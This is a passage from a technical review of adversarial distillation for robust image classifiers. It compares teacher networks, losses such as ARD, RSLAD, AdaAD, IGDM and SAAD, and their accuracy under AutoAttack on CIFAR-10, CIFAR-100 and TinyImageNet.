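| Teacher | Weights (millions) | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 | 73.71% | 44.07% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 70.69% | 47.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 64.20% | 50.94% |
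| WideResNet-34-20, LTD | 185 | 57.71% | 50.58% |
| WideResNet-34-10, LTD | 46 | 56.94% | 52.21% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 67.73% | 49.07% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 63.38% | 41.08% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 59.53% | 49.56% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 | 55.54% | 45.33% |

The three WideResNet-28-10 teachers are the same size, but their students differ by more than eight points. The ResNet-18 teacher has the same architecture as its student, so there is no capacity gap, but the student is less robust than one trained with TRADES. A WideResNet-70-16 teacher with 24 times as many weights produced a student more than five points better.

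### Confident labels and unstable students

Lee and Chung examined four teachers more closely. The 64.20% and 56.94% teachers produced strong students, while the 73.71% and 63.38% teachers produced weak ones. On training images perturbed to fool the student, the teachers of the weak students had much lower entropy, meaning they stayed very confident, while the other two often spread their probability over several classes.

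The students of the confident teachers also overfitted. By the end of training, their accuracy under PGD-20 had fallen 5.44 and 7.01 points from their best epoch, compared with 0.20 and 0.15 points for the other two students. This is probably a different effect from the one Zi and colleagues saw, because none of their six students lost much more than half a point by the last checkpoint, and the decline with larger teachers was already present at the best checkpoint.

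To connect confidence with overfitting, Lee and Chung measured adversarial variance, which is how much a student's predictions under attack depend on the particular images it trained on. They split the training set into random halves, distilled a student on each half from the same teacher, and attacked both students. If S_D is the student trained on data D and x'_D is the image perturbed to fool it, the variance is

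$$\mathbb{E}_{x,D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(G(x)\,\|\,S_D(x'_D)\big)\Big],\qquad G(x)\propto\exp\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[\log S_D(x'_D)\big]$$

G(x) is the students' average prediction, a geometric mean rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that, with two classes, one student predicts (0.8, 0.2) and the other predicts (0.2, 0.8). Then G is (0.5, 0.5) and the variance is about 0.22. The variance is zero if the students agree. The expected cross-entropy under attack is the sum of this variance, a bias term and the noise in the labels.

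The variance was 0.006 with the 56.94% teacher, 0.027 with the 64.20% teacher, 0.083 with the 73.71% teacher and 0.306 with the 63.38% teacher. Splitting the data into more parts raised all four values but did not change their order.

Teachers differ in many ways, so this pattern alone doesn't show that confidence is the cause. Lee and Chung therefore took the good 64.20% teacher and mixed a growing share of the true label into its predictions. Variance rose steadily with that share, and robust overfitting rose too. This is their most direct evidence, but mixing in the true label corrects the teacher's mistakes as well as raising its confidence. In Seguin and colleagues' clean-image experiments, corrections alone removed nearly all the student's robustness. Lowering the teacher's temperature would be a cleaner test, because it sharpens the labels without changing which class ranks first.

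### Attacks that do not transfer to the teacher

A robust teacher may stay confident on x' simply because an attack on the student hardly affects it. Lee and Chung call a training image transferable if the student's attack moves the teacher's prediction most of the way towards what an attack on the teacher itself would produce. With x'_T for the image perturbed to fool the teacher, the criterion is

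$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x')\,\|\,T(x)\big)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x')\,\|\,T(x'_T)\big)$$

In the cat example, the teacher's clean prediction for cat, dog, deer and truck was (0.60, 0.30, 0.08, 0.02). Suppose an attack on the teacher changes it to (0.35, 0.50, 0.12, 0.03). If the student's attack changes the teacher's prediction to (0.45, 0.41, 0.11, 0.03), the result diverges by 0.046 from the clean prediction and by 0.022 from the prediction under the teacher's attack, and the image is transferable. If the student's attack gives (0.58, 0.32, 0.08, 0.02) instead, the divergences are 0.001 and 0.110, and the image is not transferable.

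With the two good teachers, 98.1% and 67.7% of training images were transferable, compared with 19.9% and 14.9% for the two bad ones. Across all 15 teachers, students were generally more robust when a larger share of images was transferable. Transferable does not mean that the attack fools the teacher. Even on the 20% of training images where the bad teachers were least certain, they correctly classified more than 94% of the student's adversarial images.

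However, the share also depends on how the student is trained. When Lee and Chung used stronger attacks to train a student with the 63.38% teacher, the share rose, and the student's AutoAttack accuracy rose almost in proportion. A low share could therefore be both a cause and a result of weak training.

A more direct experiment gave a weak result. Lee and Chung trained a student from the 73.71% teacher for 90 epochs, sorted the training images by the criterion, and continued training on only one group. The 4,839 transferable images gave 44.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 43.05% for the other 45,161 and 44.42% for the full set. About a tenth of the images worked nearly as well as all of them, but removing the supposedly harmful ones did not make the student more robust. In their 2026 paper, Lee and Chung describe the lack of transferable images as a symptom.

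### SAAD: less weight where the teacher is confident

Instead of discarding images, Lee and Chung's method gives them different weights. Sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD) multiplies each image's loss by the entropy of the teacher's prediction on x':

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SAAD}}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[H\big(T(x')\big)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{base}}\Big]$$

The base loss is AdaAD with IGDM's gradient-matching term. An image gets a weight of 0.95 if the teacher predicts (0.60, 0.30, 0.08, 0.02) and 0.12 if the teacher predicts (0.98, 0.01, 0.005, 0.005), so the first image counts about eight times as much as the second.

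Entropy serves as an imperfect proxy for the transferability criterion, which would require a separate attack on the teacher for every image. In a random pair of one transferable and one non-transferable image, the teacher's entropy is higher on the transferable one about 77% of the time. Lee and Chung derive a lower bound linking entropy to transferability, but acknowledge that it is uninformative for very confident teachers.

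A variant called SAAD-C recovers some clean accuracy by adding a term for clean images:

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\Big(1-\frac{H(T(x'))}{\log K}\Big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)\Big]$$

The highest possible entropy is log K, where K is the number of classes. The images that SAAD nearly ignores therefore still help the student classify clean photographs.

The table compares both methods with IGDM, the strongest earlier distillation method in all five tests. But in the three CIFAR-10 tests, TRADES without a teacher gave a more robust network than IGDM. The percentage in each row's label is the teacher's AutoAttack accuracy.

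| Dataset, student and teacher | IGDM, clean | IGDM, AutoAttack | SAAD, clean | SAAD, AutoAttack | SAAD-C, clean | SAAD-C, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 73.71% | 84.75% | 44.94% | 84.27% | 50.34% | 85.54% | 50.14% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 63.38% | 85.67% | 44.76% | 83.69% | 50.35% | 86.39% | 49.72% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2, 73.71% | 84.07% | 43.57% | 82.04% | 49.88% | 85.16% | 49.34% |
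| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, 42.66% | 56.36% | 24.81% | 59.11% | 27.58% | 59.57% | 27.21% |
| TinyImageNet, PreActResNet-18, 31.30% | 57.15% | 22.52% | 57.16% | 23.42% | 57.33% | 22.69% |

SAAD adds five to six points to IGDM's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and less on the other datasets. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain these gains, because the student trained with the 63.38% teacher also gained almost six points under RayS, an attack that doesn't use gradients.

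Part of SAAD's gain over IGDM comes from weight averaging, which IGDM did not use. When Lee and Chung added averaging to IGDM with the 63.38% teacher, IGDM's accuracy rose from 44.76% to 48.18%, so the entropy weights account for the remaining gain of about two points. The weights helped only when they were based on the teacher's entropy on the attacked image. Using entropy on the clean image gave 47.85%, no better than averaging alone.

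Early stopping might have closed much of the remaining gap between RSLAD and SAAD. The figures appear to come from the end of training, since ordinary adversarial training scores only 40.85% in the same comparison. With the 73.71% teacher, the RSLAD student ended at 47.17% under PGD-20, while SAAD ended at 53.39%. The RSLAD student had lost 5.44 points since its peak, which must have been near 52.6%.

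Choosing a different teacher works even better. A student trained with SAAD on the 73.71% teacher is almost two points less robust than one trained with plain RSLAD on the 56.94% teacher. With the LTD-trained WideResNet-34-20 as teacher, SAAD reached 52.69% and IGDM 52.55%, so the weights add almost nothing when the teacher is suitable. Lee and Chung present SAAD as a safe default for people who cannot choose their teacher or do not know how well it will work.

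### Images that a small network cannot learn robustly

The first paper did not explain why confident labels harm a student even though nearly all of them are correct. In their second paper, Lee and Chung trace the harm to a minority of training images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly.

To find these images, they trained 60 networks of each architecture, using ten random seeds for each of six methods: adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with four different teachers. They took each network at its most robust epoch and attacked the training images with ten-step PGD. An image counts as robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks get it wrong, and as learnable if all 60 get it right.

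Of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 8,979 were unlearnable for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18, 1,697 for WideResNet-28-10 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. The paper gives identical WideResNet-34-10 totals for CIFAR-100, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error. Lee and Chung conclude that larger networks can represent robust features that smaller ones cannot. But larger networks also memorise training images faster, and some may have memorised some of these images before their most robust epoch. Testing the networks on similar images left out of training would distinguish between these explanations.

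A test with random labels supports the idea that small networks can only memorise these images. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the 5,217 unlearnable images and trained a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training. It still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on them by the end of training, and its accuracy on test images rose and fell just as it does with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images badly damaged test accuracy. So the network evidently learned little from the unlearnable images' correct labels that it could use on other images. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* also attributes the problem to memorising hard images.

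### A two-layer model of the failure

Lee and Chung built a simple mathematical model of how a confident teacher causes this memorisation. The model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each image consists of several patches, each a list of d numbers. One patch contains a signal that identifies the class, and the others contain random noise. The signal is c·y·u in a learnable image and c·y·v in an unlearnable one, where u and v are perpendicular directions and c is the signal's strength.

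The student is a two-layer network whose score simplifies to

$$S(x)=\sum_r\sum_p\langle w_r,x_p\rangle^3$$

where x_p is a patch and w_r is the list of weights in one of the network's filters. A positive score means class +1. Lee and Chung force every w_r to stay perpendicular to v, so the signal in an unlearnable image contributes nothing to the score. They then compare two teachers that are both confident and correct on learnable images. The Bad Teacher also detects v and is confident on the unlearnable images, while the Good Teacher cannot detect v and gives each class a probability of one half.

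Let q be the teacher's probability for the true class and σ the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. The loss is soft-label cross-entropy, so its gradient is again the student's probability minus the target's:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\,(yS(x'))}=\sigma\big(yS(x')\big)-q$$

On an unlearnable image, the student's score starts near zero, which gives a probability of 0.5. The Bad Teacher's target q is almost 1, so the gradient is about −0.5 and training keeps pushing the score up. Only the noise patches can raise it, so the student memorises their noise. With the Good Teacher, q is 0.5, so the gradient is close to zero and doesn't push the student to memorise the noise.

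By the theorem, the student learns u from either teacher with high probability. With the Good Teacher, the student's response to noise stays as small as it was before training, and its error under attack on new learnable images approaches zero. With the Bad Teacher, the student memorises the noise of at least one unlearnable image, and its error under attack on new learnable images is at least about one half. Adversarial training on hard labels fails in the same way, but succeeds if the training set contains no unlearnable images.

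Memorised noise harms predictions on new images because it gives an attacker a direction to exploit. Suppose a filter has memorised a noise patch whose values have a typical size ν. An attacker who moves every value of a new patch by ε in the direction of the filter's weights changes the filter's response by roughly ε/ν. The theoretical model assumes that ε is much larger than ν, so this change can outweigh the learned signal. The student still classifies the image correctly without the attack. Something similar happens in real networks. In adversarial training of a ResNet-18, about 10% of test images withstood PGD-20 at the best epoch but not at the last. Without an attack, the network from the last epoch still classified more than 95% of those images correctly.

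The model's assumptions are far from conditions on CIFAR-10. The number of unlearnable images can grow no faster than the logarithm of d, but for ResNet-18 they make up a tenth of the training set. The number of values in each patch must exceed the square of the number of training images, up to constant factors, so 50,000 images would require billions of values per patch. The Bad Teacher has to be so confident that its labels are practically hard, and the Good Teacher has to be completely uncertain. The model also assumes that the student cannot detect v, so it does not explain why a small network would lack a robust feature.

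The training attack is also limited to the signal patch, while the test attack can alter the whole input. Lee and Chung argue that failure under such idealised conditions must come from the teacher's labels. But this limit makes the student more likely to fail, because it never trains against perturbations along the memorised noise. Ordinary adversarial training would include those perturbations and might discourage some of the memorisation.

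### Testing the account on CIFAR-10

Lee and Chung next built CIFAR-10 training sets from learnable images and replaced between 0% and 20% of them with unlearnable ones. Robust overfitting worsened as the share of unlearnable images increased, both with adversarial training and with ARD from the confident 63.38% teacher. With ARD from the 56.94% teacher, test accuracy stayed stable even when 20% of the images were unlearnable. That student's robust accuracy on its own training images levelled off below 100%, as one would expect if it did not fit the unlearnable ones.

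Changing the perturbation limit is another test, because fewer images are unlearnable when the attack is weaker. The table gives the number of unlearnable images for ResNet-18 and the robust accuracy of students trained and tested at each limit. The accuracies appear to be for PGD-20.

| Limit | Unlearnable images | Student of the 56.94% teacher | Student of the 63.38% teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
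| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18% | 79.46% |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03% | 65.47% |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.37% | 52.34% |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 41.85% |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11% | 35.31% |

At a perturbation limit of 2/255, there are almost no unlearnable images, and the teachers are nearly equivalent. The gap between their students grows to almost 14 points at 8/255. This fits the account well, but robust overfitting is mild at small limits anyway, so any other cause of overfitting would produce much the same pattern.

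To choose a teacher, one can adversarially train a network with the student's architecture, collect the training images it misclassifies under attack at its most robust epoch, and measure each candidate teacher's average entropy on the attacked versions. The teacher with the highest entropy should be best. Lee and Chung tested this on 19 public CIFAR-10 models and found a correlation above 0.9 between this entropy and the student's robust accuracy. The teacher's own AutoAttack accuracy was not a useful guide. The contrast between a high-entropy and a low-entropy teacher also held for five distillation losses, and teachers saved at their best and last epochs differed in the same way.

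The rule needs only one extra training run and should save far more than that if it rules out a bad teacher. It is less clear whether the rule works because of the unlearnable images. On those images, the 56.94% teacher has an entropy of 1.91, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten classes. That teacher was trained with LTD, which uses softened labels, so its predictions are probably soft on other images too. Lee and Chung compare their rule with clean and robust accuracy, but a comparison with the teacher's average entropy over the whole training set would be more informative.

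### Rival explanations

Lee and Chung wrote both papers, and no other group appears to have tested the roles they give to transferable and unlearnable images. The link between confident teachers and weak students has some independent support. Seguin and colleagues found that robustness transferred poorly from teachers that had fitted their training images too closely. But strong teachers don't always produce weak students. On CIFAR-100, Lee and colleagues found that AdaAD's advantage over other methods was largest with strong teachers, and that IGDM improved on the other methods with every teacher they tried.

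Yin, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Distillation Based on Slack Matching and Attribution Region Alignment*, independently found the same pattern using five CIFAR-10 teachers with AutoAttack accuracies from 51.72% to 59.64%. With several losses, the ResNet-18 student became less robust as the teacher's robustness increased. They attribute this to KL, arguing that when the two networks' predictions are far apart, a student that tries to match the teacher's exact probabilities copies noise in them.

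Their remedy is to match the order of the classes, using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

where d_k is the difference between the teacher's and the student's rank for class k. In training they use a smooth approximation of the ranks, and they also train the student to rely on the same image regions as the teacher. They report more robust students than earlier methods produced.

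We can't tell from this result which explanation is right. A teacher that predicts (0.98, 0.012, 0.005, 0.003) ranks the classes in the same order as one that predicts (0.60, 0.30, 0.08, 0.02), so rank matching discards most of the teacher's confidence. If that confidence harms the student, rank matching should help for that reason alone.

The two groups disagree about which images deserve more weight. Yin and colleagues follow IAD and give the teacher more weight when it is confident and correct on x', which is where SAAD gives it the least. IAD addresses teachers that the student's attack fools, whereas Lee and Chung are concerned with teachers that the attack barely affects. A weighting that suits one kind of teacher could therefore be wrong for the other.

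Wang and colleagues accept the capacity explanation but argue that the loss makes the problem worse by matching one prediction at a time. They add a term that compares how the two networks' predictions change between x and x'. It treats T(x), T(x') and the true label as three points, and trains the student to reproduce the angle at the true label. They report that this makes the student less sensitive to the choice of teacher. Like IGDM's term, it transfers information about how the teacher responds to an attack, which a single soft label leaves out. It could therefore help whether the underlying problem is capacity or confidence.

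## Comparing the objectives on the same teacher and student

The choice of teacher can change a student's robust accuracy by ten points, so comparing losses has little value unless they all use the same teacher. The table below lists the main losses. In it, P is PeerAiD's peer network, and x'' is the second point in CGARD's search.

| Loss | Target for the student on x' | Teacher's input | Distance | Inner search |
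|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | y | no teacher | cross-entropy | CE(y, S(x')) |
| TRADES | S(x) | no separate teacher | KL | KL(S(x)‖S(x')) |
| ARD | T(x) | x | KL | CE(y, S(x')) |
| RSLAD | T(x) | x | KL | KL(T(x)‖S(x')) |
| LBGAT | an ordinary network's logits on x | x | squared error | CE(y, S(x')) |
| IAD | T(x) and S(x) | x for the target, x' for the weight | KL | CE(y, S(x')) |
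| AKD | a mix of T(x') and y | x' | cross-entropy | CE(y, S(x')) |
| MTARD and B-MTARD | T(x') | x' | KL | CE(y, S(x')) |
| AdaAD | T(x') | x' | KL | KL(T(x')‖S(x')) |
| AdaAD with IGDM | T(x') and the change in the teacher's logits around x | points on both sides of x | KL | KL(T(x')‖S(x')) |
| MMARD | T(x') and the angle that T(x) and T(x') form at y | x and x' | KL and Huber loss | KL(T(x')‖S(x')) |
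| PeerAiD | y, P(x') and S(x) | x in the search, x' for the target | cross-entropy and KL | KL(P(x)‖S(x')) |
| CGARD | a mix of T(x'') and T(x') | x'' and x' | KL | symmetric KL between S(x') and T(x'') |

Several of these losses also have a term for clean images, and few pairs differ in only one respect. The additions to AdaAD are easier to interpret because IGDM and MMARD each add one term to it. MMARD, by Wang and colleagues, keeps AdaAD's search and main target, and its added term compares the angles using a Huber loss (a squared error that becomes linear for large errors).

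### Five losses and two teachers

Lee and Chung (2026) trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with five losses and two teachers. The first teacher was the LTD-trained WideResNet-34-20, with 57.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the second was a WideResNet-70-16, with 66.10%. The first teacher's average entropy was 1.88 and the second's was 0.06 on attacked versions of the images that a ResNet-18 cannot learn robustly. Every student trained for 200 epochs with the published settings for its loss. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at the end of training.

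| Loss | High-entropy teacher | Low-entropy teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 49.62% | 40.07% | 9.55 |
| IAD | 48.66% | 40.49% | 8.17 |
| RSLAD | 49.86% | 38.40% | 11.46 |
| AdaAD | 52.08% | 40.51% | 11.57 |
| IGDM | 52.73% | 43.91% | 8.82 |

The best and worst losses are 4.1 points apart with the high-entropy teacher and 5.5 points apart with the low-entropy teacher. Changing the teacher changes the result by 9.9 points on average. Even the worst loss with the high-entropy teacher beats the best loss with the low-entropy one by almost five points, although the low-entropy teacher is much more robust.

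About half of the teacher's effect appears late in training. Under PGD-20, the two groups of students end 12.5 points apart on average, but by then the low-entropy teacher's students have fallen 7.2 points from their peak and the other students 0.5. If those drops also refer to PGD-20, as they do in Lee and Chung's earlier paper, the groups were 5.8 points apart at their peaks. Students trained with different losses differed by about four points at that stage, so with early stopping the choice of loss matters almost as much as the choice between these two teachers.

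Overfitting does not explain the ranking of the losses, though, because AdaAD gives a more robust network than ARD despite overfitting more. With the high-entropy teacher, the AdaAD student's robust accuracy is 31 points higher on training images than on test images, compared with 22 points for the ARD student.

### Six losses and fifteen teachers

Lee and Chung (2025) tested six losses with each of their 15 CIFAR-10 teachers, again using ResNet-18 students. The next table summarises the 90 AutoAttack results. In it, IGDM means AdaAD with the IGDM term. The last column shows, for each loss, how many teachers produced a student that beat a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher, which reached 46.46%.

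| Loss | Average | Worst teacher | Best teacher | Beats TRADES with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 45.2% | 40.64% | 50.82% | 4 teachers |
| IAD | 45.2% | 40.52% | 50.55% | 5 teachers |
| AKD | 45.2% | 40.61% | 50.95% | 4 teachers |
| RSLAD | 47.6% | 41.08% | 52.21% | 11 teachers |
| AdaAD | 49.1% | 42.87% | 53.24% | 12 teachers |
| IGDM | 49.6% | 43.92% | 53.45% | 12 teachers |

The averages for the six losses span 4.4 points, while those for the 15 teachers span ten. The teacher accounts for about 68% of the variance in the 90 results, the loss for 29%, and their interaction for 3%. These shares depend on the sample, and the loss would account for more of the variance with a narrower choice of teachers. Because the interaction is small, the losses rank in much the same order whichever teacher they use, at least for this student and dataset.

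### Students with and without a teacher

Lee and Chung's main experiments used very robust teachers that tend to produce weak students. The AutoAttack results below are for the older methods, averaged over three training runs. The students are ResNet-18s on the CIFAR datasets and a PreActResNet-18 on TinyImageNet. The percentage in each heading is the teacher's own accuracy.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 73.71% | CIFAR-10, 63.38% | CIFAR-100, 42.66% | TinyImageNet, 31.30% |
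|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 40.85% | 40.85% | 18.66% | 10.91% |
| TRADES, no teacher | 46.46% | 46.46% | 22.32% | 13.33% |
| ARD | 41.66% | 40.79% | 20.84% | 19.90% |
| IAD | 41.80% | 40.70% | 21.00% | 20.56% |
| RSLAD | 44.42% | 40.57% | 22.66% | 21.42% |
| AKD | 41.79% | 40.95% | 20.61% | 17.73% |
| AdaAD | 44.55% | 43.27% | 23.15% | 22.11% |
| IGDM | 44.94% | 44.76% | 24.81% | 22.52% |

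On CIFAR-10, TRADES achieves higher robust accuracy than all six distillation losses with both teachers. It also leads with MobileNetV2 students, at 46.50% against 44.83% for the best distilled one. Part of the lead reflects the usual trade-off between robust and clean accuracy, since the distilled ResNet-18s have one to three points more clean accuracy.

On TinyImageNet, by contrast, every distillation loss beats TRADES by at least four points under AutoAttack and by at least eleven on clean images. The TRADES baseline looks weak, because Wu and colleagues ended training with 16.40% on the same dataset, but all six losses also beat that figure. A shortage of training images can't fully explain the advantage over TRADES, because CIFAR-100 also has only 500 per class and three of the six losses trail TRADES there.

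For their CGARD paper, Li and colleagues retrained several older methods with a teacher less robust than these. The teacher, a WideResNet-34-10 trained by squeeze training, has 54.33% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 29.19% on CIFAR-100. The students trained for 300 epochs.

| Training | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
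| Adversarial training, no teacher | 48.04% | 45.11% | 24.68% | 23.25% |
| TRADES, no teacher | 47.63% | 46.51% | 22.69% | 23.18% |
| Squeeze training, no teacher | 50.01% | 47.12% | 26.04% | 24.64% |
| ARD | 50.01% | 48.67% | 26.42% | 26.02% |
| IAD | 50.10% | 48.06% | 26.80% | 26.36% |
| RSLAD | 51.49% | 50.28% | 28.00% | 26.94% |
| AdaAD | 52.02% | 49.95% | 27.80% | 25.55% |
| PeerAiD | 50.25% | 48.76% | 27.97% | 26.92% |

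All the distillation methods beat adversarial training and TRADES here. Squeeze training is a stricter baseline because it applies the teacher's own training method to the student without distillation. On CIFAR-10, a squeeze-trained ResNet-18 does exactly as well as one distilled with ARD, and AdaAD does two points better. The four losses that use the pretrained teacher (PeerAiD trains its own) differ by 1.4 to 2.2 points, a much smaller spread than in Lee and Chung's experiments.

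### Which rankings hold up

AdaAD consistently outperforms RSLAD for ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10. It did so with all 15 teachers in Lee and Chung's 2025 paper, with both teachers in their 2026 paper, and in tests by Li and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, who designed AdaAD.

Comparisons of AdaAD and RSLAD with MobileNetV2 students on CIFAR-100 give conflicting results. Huang and colleagues put AdaAD 1.4 points ahead, Li and colleagues put it 1.4 points behind, and Lee, Cho and Kim's IGDM paper put it 2.4 points behind. The three groups used different teachers, and Huang and colleagues removed RSLAD's clean-image term. AdaAD's target, which changes with every perturbation, may also be harder for a small student to match, but AdaAD narrowly beat RSLAD with MobileNetV2 students in Lee and Chung's CIFAR-10 tests, so student size alone can't explain the reversal.

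RSLAD usually beats ARD. It leads by 0.9 to 1.6 points in all four of Li and colleagues' settings, and it leads with all 15 teachers in Lee and Chung's larger experiment. The exceptions involve very confident teachers, including the low-entropy WideResNet-70-16, where ARD leads by 1.7 points. On TinyImageNet, ARD led by almost three points in the B-MTARD experiments, but RSLAD led by 1.5 points in Lee and Chung's.

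The average scores of ARD, IAD and AKD over the 15 teachers are within 0.1 points of each other, and IAD beats ARD with five teachers and loses with ten. All three search for x' by attacking the true label. RSLAD, AdaAD and IGDM use the teacher in the search, and they score higher on average. This fits the finding by Zi and colleagues that changing ARD's search alone improved the student. But the two groups also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the search explains the higher scores.

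IGDM beats plain AdaAD by an average of 0.4 points, and the gap is often too small to mean much for a single teacher. But IGDM did better with 14 of the 15 teachers and tied with the other, which would be very unlikely if the extra term did nothing.

### Averaging weights removes much of the difference

Lee and Chung also retrained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with weight averaging for each of the six losses, using the confident WideResNet-28-10 teacher (63.38%). Their own method averages the student's weights from epoch 95 of 200.

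| Loss | AutoAttack, ordinary training | AutoAttack, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.79% | 46.12% |
| IAD | 40.70% | 46.10% |
| RSLAD | 40.57% | 46.60% |
| AKD | 40.95% | 46.04% |
| AdaAD | 43.27% | 46.19% |
| IGDM | 44.76% | 48.18% |

Averaging adds five to six points to the first four losses and about three to the other two. AdaAD leads RSLAD by 2.7 points before averaging but trails it by 0.4 afterwards, when all the losses except IGDM are within 0.6 points of each other. With this teacher, AdaAD's advantage evidently came from overfitting less, which averaging also achieves with almost no overhead. IGDM keeps a lead of 1.6 points, so its extra term seems to help in some other way.

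The choice of checkpoint has a similar effect. A ResNet-18 adversarially trained without a teacher scores 48.04% in Li and colleagues' table and 40.85% in Lee and Chung's, which reports the end of training. Li and colleagues do not state which checkpoint they used, but their higher score suggests it was the best one, since Zi and colleagues' adversarially trained network ended at about 41% after the same 300 epochs. The seven-point difference is well above the 4.4-point range of the six losses' averages over Lee and Chung's 15 teachers. How much distillation seems to help therefore depends heavily on which baseline checkpoint is used.

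### Chance, settings and home advantage

Lee and Chung report standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.60 points under AutoAttack for the six losses on CIFAR-10, over three training runs. If the standard deviation is 0.4, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.57, so a gap would have to exceed roughly 1.1 points to be distinguishable from chance. Averaging three runs of each method lowers that threshold to about 0.65 points.

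The test set also adds some uncertainty. If two networks disagree on 10% of the 10,000 test images, the measured difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 0.3 points.

Many published improvements are smaller than this. CGARD beats the strongest older method in each of Li and colleagues' four settings by 0.44 to 0.72 points, and the paper doesn't report variation between runs. None of those leads would be convincing alone, but the fact that all four favor CGARD is some evidence of a real improvement.

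Training settings can shift results by even more. Three experiments have distilled the LTD-trained WideResNet-34-20 into a ResNet-18 with RSLAD on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues got 48.66%, while Lee and Chung got 50.58% in their first paper and 49.86% in their second. Between Lee and Chung's two papers, RSLAD's lead over ARD shrank from 1.80 points to 0.24. One known difference is the weight decay, which was 0.0005 in the first paper and 0.0002 in the second. Pang and colleagues found that this setting alone could change an adversarially trained network's accuracy by several points.

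The same method name can refer to different losses. Zi and colleagues gave RSLAD's clean-image term a sixth of the weight, but Lee and Chung (2025) omit the term from their list of losses and say that earlier work set it to zero in practice. They also describe IGDM's penalty in two ways. One version compares the logits at x + δ and x − δ, as the original does, and the other compares those at x + δ and x.

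Lee and Chung's 2026 comparison keeps the published settings for every loss, so it measures how well those settings work with a confident teacher. The settings suited the teachers of their time, and a very confident teacher might need a higher temperature. A retuned RSLAD might lose less than 11 points.

The results may also depend on who runs the comparison. CGARD and SAAD each come first in their own papers. IGDM's lead over the older losses also comes from tests by one of its designers, Hongsin Lee, who was the first author of the IGDM paper and of both of Lee and Chung's papers. Li and colleagues' CGARD comparison does not include IGDM. Designers know best how to tune their own methods, so even careful tests can favor those methods. The most informative rows in these tables are often those that compare two methods the researchers did not invent, such as ARD and RSLAD in the tests by Li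 and colleagues.

### Clean accuracy and training time

Clean accuracy explains little of the ranking on CIFAR-10. In Lee and Chung's test of five losses, the students' clean accuracies differ by 0.4 points with the low-entropy teacher and by 1.3 points with the high-entropy one. AdaAD has the highest clean accuracy of the distillation methods in all four of Li and colleagues' settings. RSLAD is more robust in three of them, but someone who values both clean accuracy and robustness might still prefer AdaAD in those three.

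The trade-off is clearer on CIFAR-100. In Lee and Chung's experiment, adding IGDM to AdaAD raised AutoAttack accuracy from 23.15% to 24.81% but lowered clean accuracy from 58.57% to 56.36%. In the original IGDM experiments, which used a different teacher and a penalty weight tuned for each case, clean accuracy fell little or not at all.

Training times differ far more than accuracies do. On one GPU, Lee and Chung completed about 17.8 epochs an hour with ARD, 10.9 with RSLAD, 1.23 with AdaAD and 1.17 with IGDM. A 200-epoch run would take about 11 hours with ARD and almost seven days with AdaAD. Following gradients through the teacher also raises peak memory use from 4.7 to 26.8 gigabytes.

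One AdaAD run thus takes long enough to fit ARD runs with 14 different teachers. With its best teacher, ARD reached 50.82% on CIFAR-10, which matches or beats AdaAD's result with ten of the 15 teachers. When several teachers are available, it is better to use the first few days to try them with a fast loss than to train one student with a slow loss. AdaAD still adds 2.4 points once the best teacher is known.

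### Other attacks and altered images

Rankings under AutoAttack do not always hold under other attacks. With the 63.38% teacher, RSLAD has the lowest AutoAttack accuracy of the six losses. Under RayS, it reaches 48.21%, ahead of ARD, IAD and AKD, which all score below 47%. AdaAD (48.68%) and IGDM (49.67%) still score higher than RSLAD.

The choice of loss seems to make hardly any difference when the attacker has no access to the student and must rely on transferred images. Li and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 images to fool a robust WideResNet and tested the ResNet-18 students on them. The five older distillation methods scored between 66.25% and 66.80%, and a squeeze-trained network without a teacher scored 66.92%.

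Lee and Chung also used OODRobustBench, which measures robustness on images unlike the training data and against attacks the network did not train on. On the altered images, which include noisy and blurred ones, IGDM had 30.40% robust accuracy, compared with 27.43% for AdaAD, 27.25% for RSLAD and 25.87% for ARD. Under unfamiliar attacks, IGDM scored 24.83% and the other five methods scored between 18.25% and 20.77%. Its lead is larger here than under AutoAttack, but without an attack, IGDM had the lowest accuracy on the altered images, at 71.19%, compared with about 74% or 75% for the others.

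### Larger images and vision-language models

The largest images in these comparisons, from TinyImageNet, are only 64 by 64 pixels. Results on full-size photographs come mainly from tests of individual methods. Chen and Lee tested LTD on ImageNet, for example, but their results do not show how ARD, RSLAD and AdaAD would rank there.

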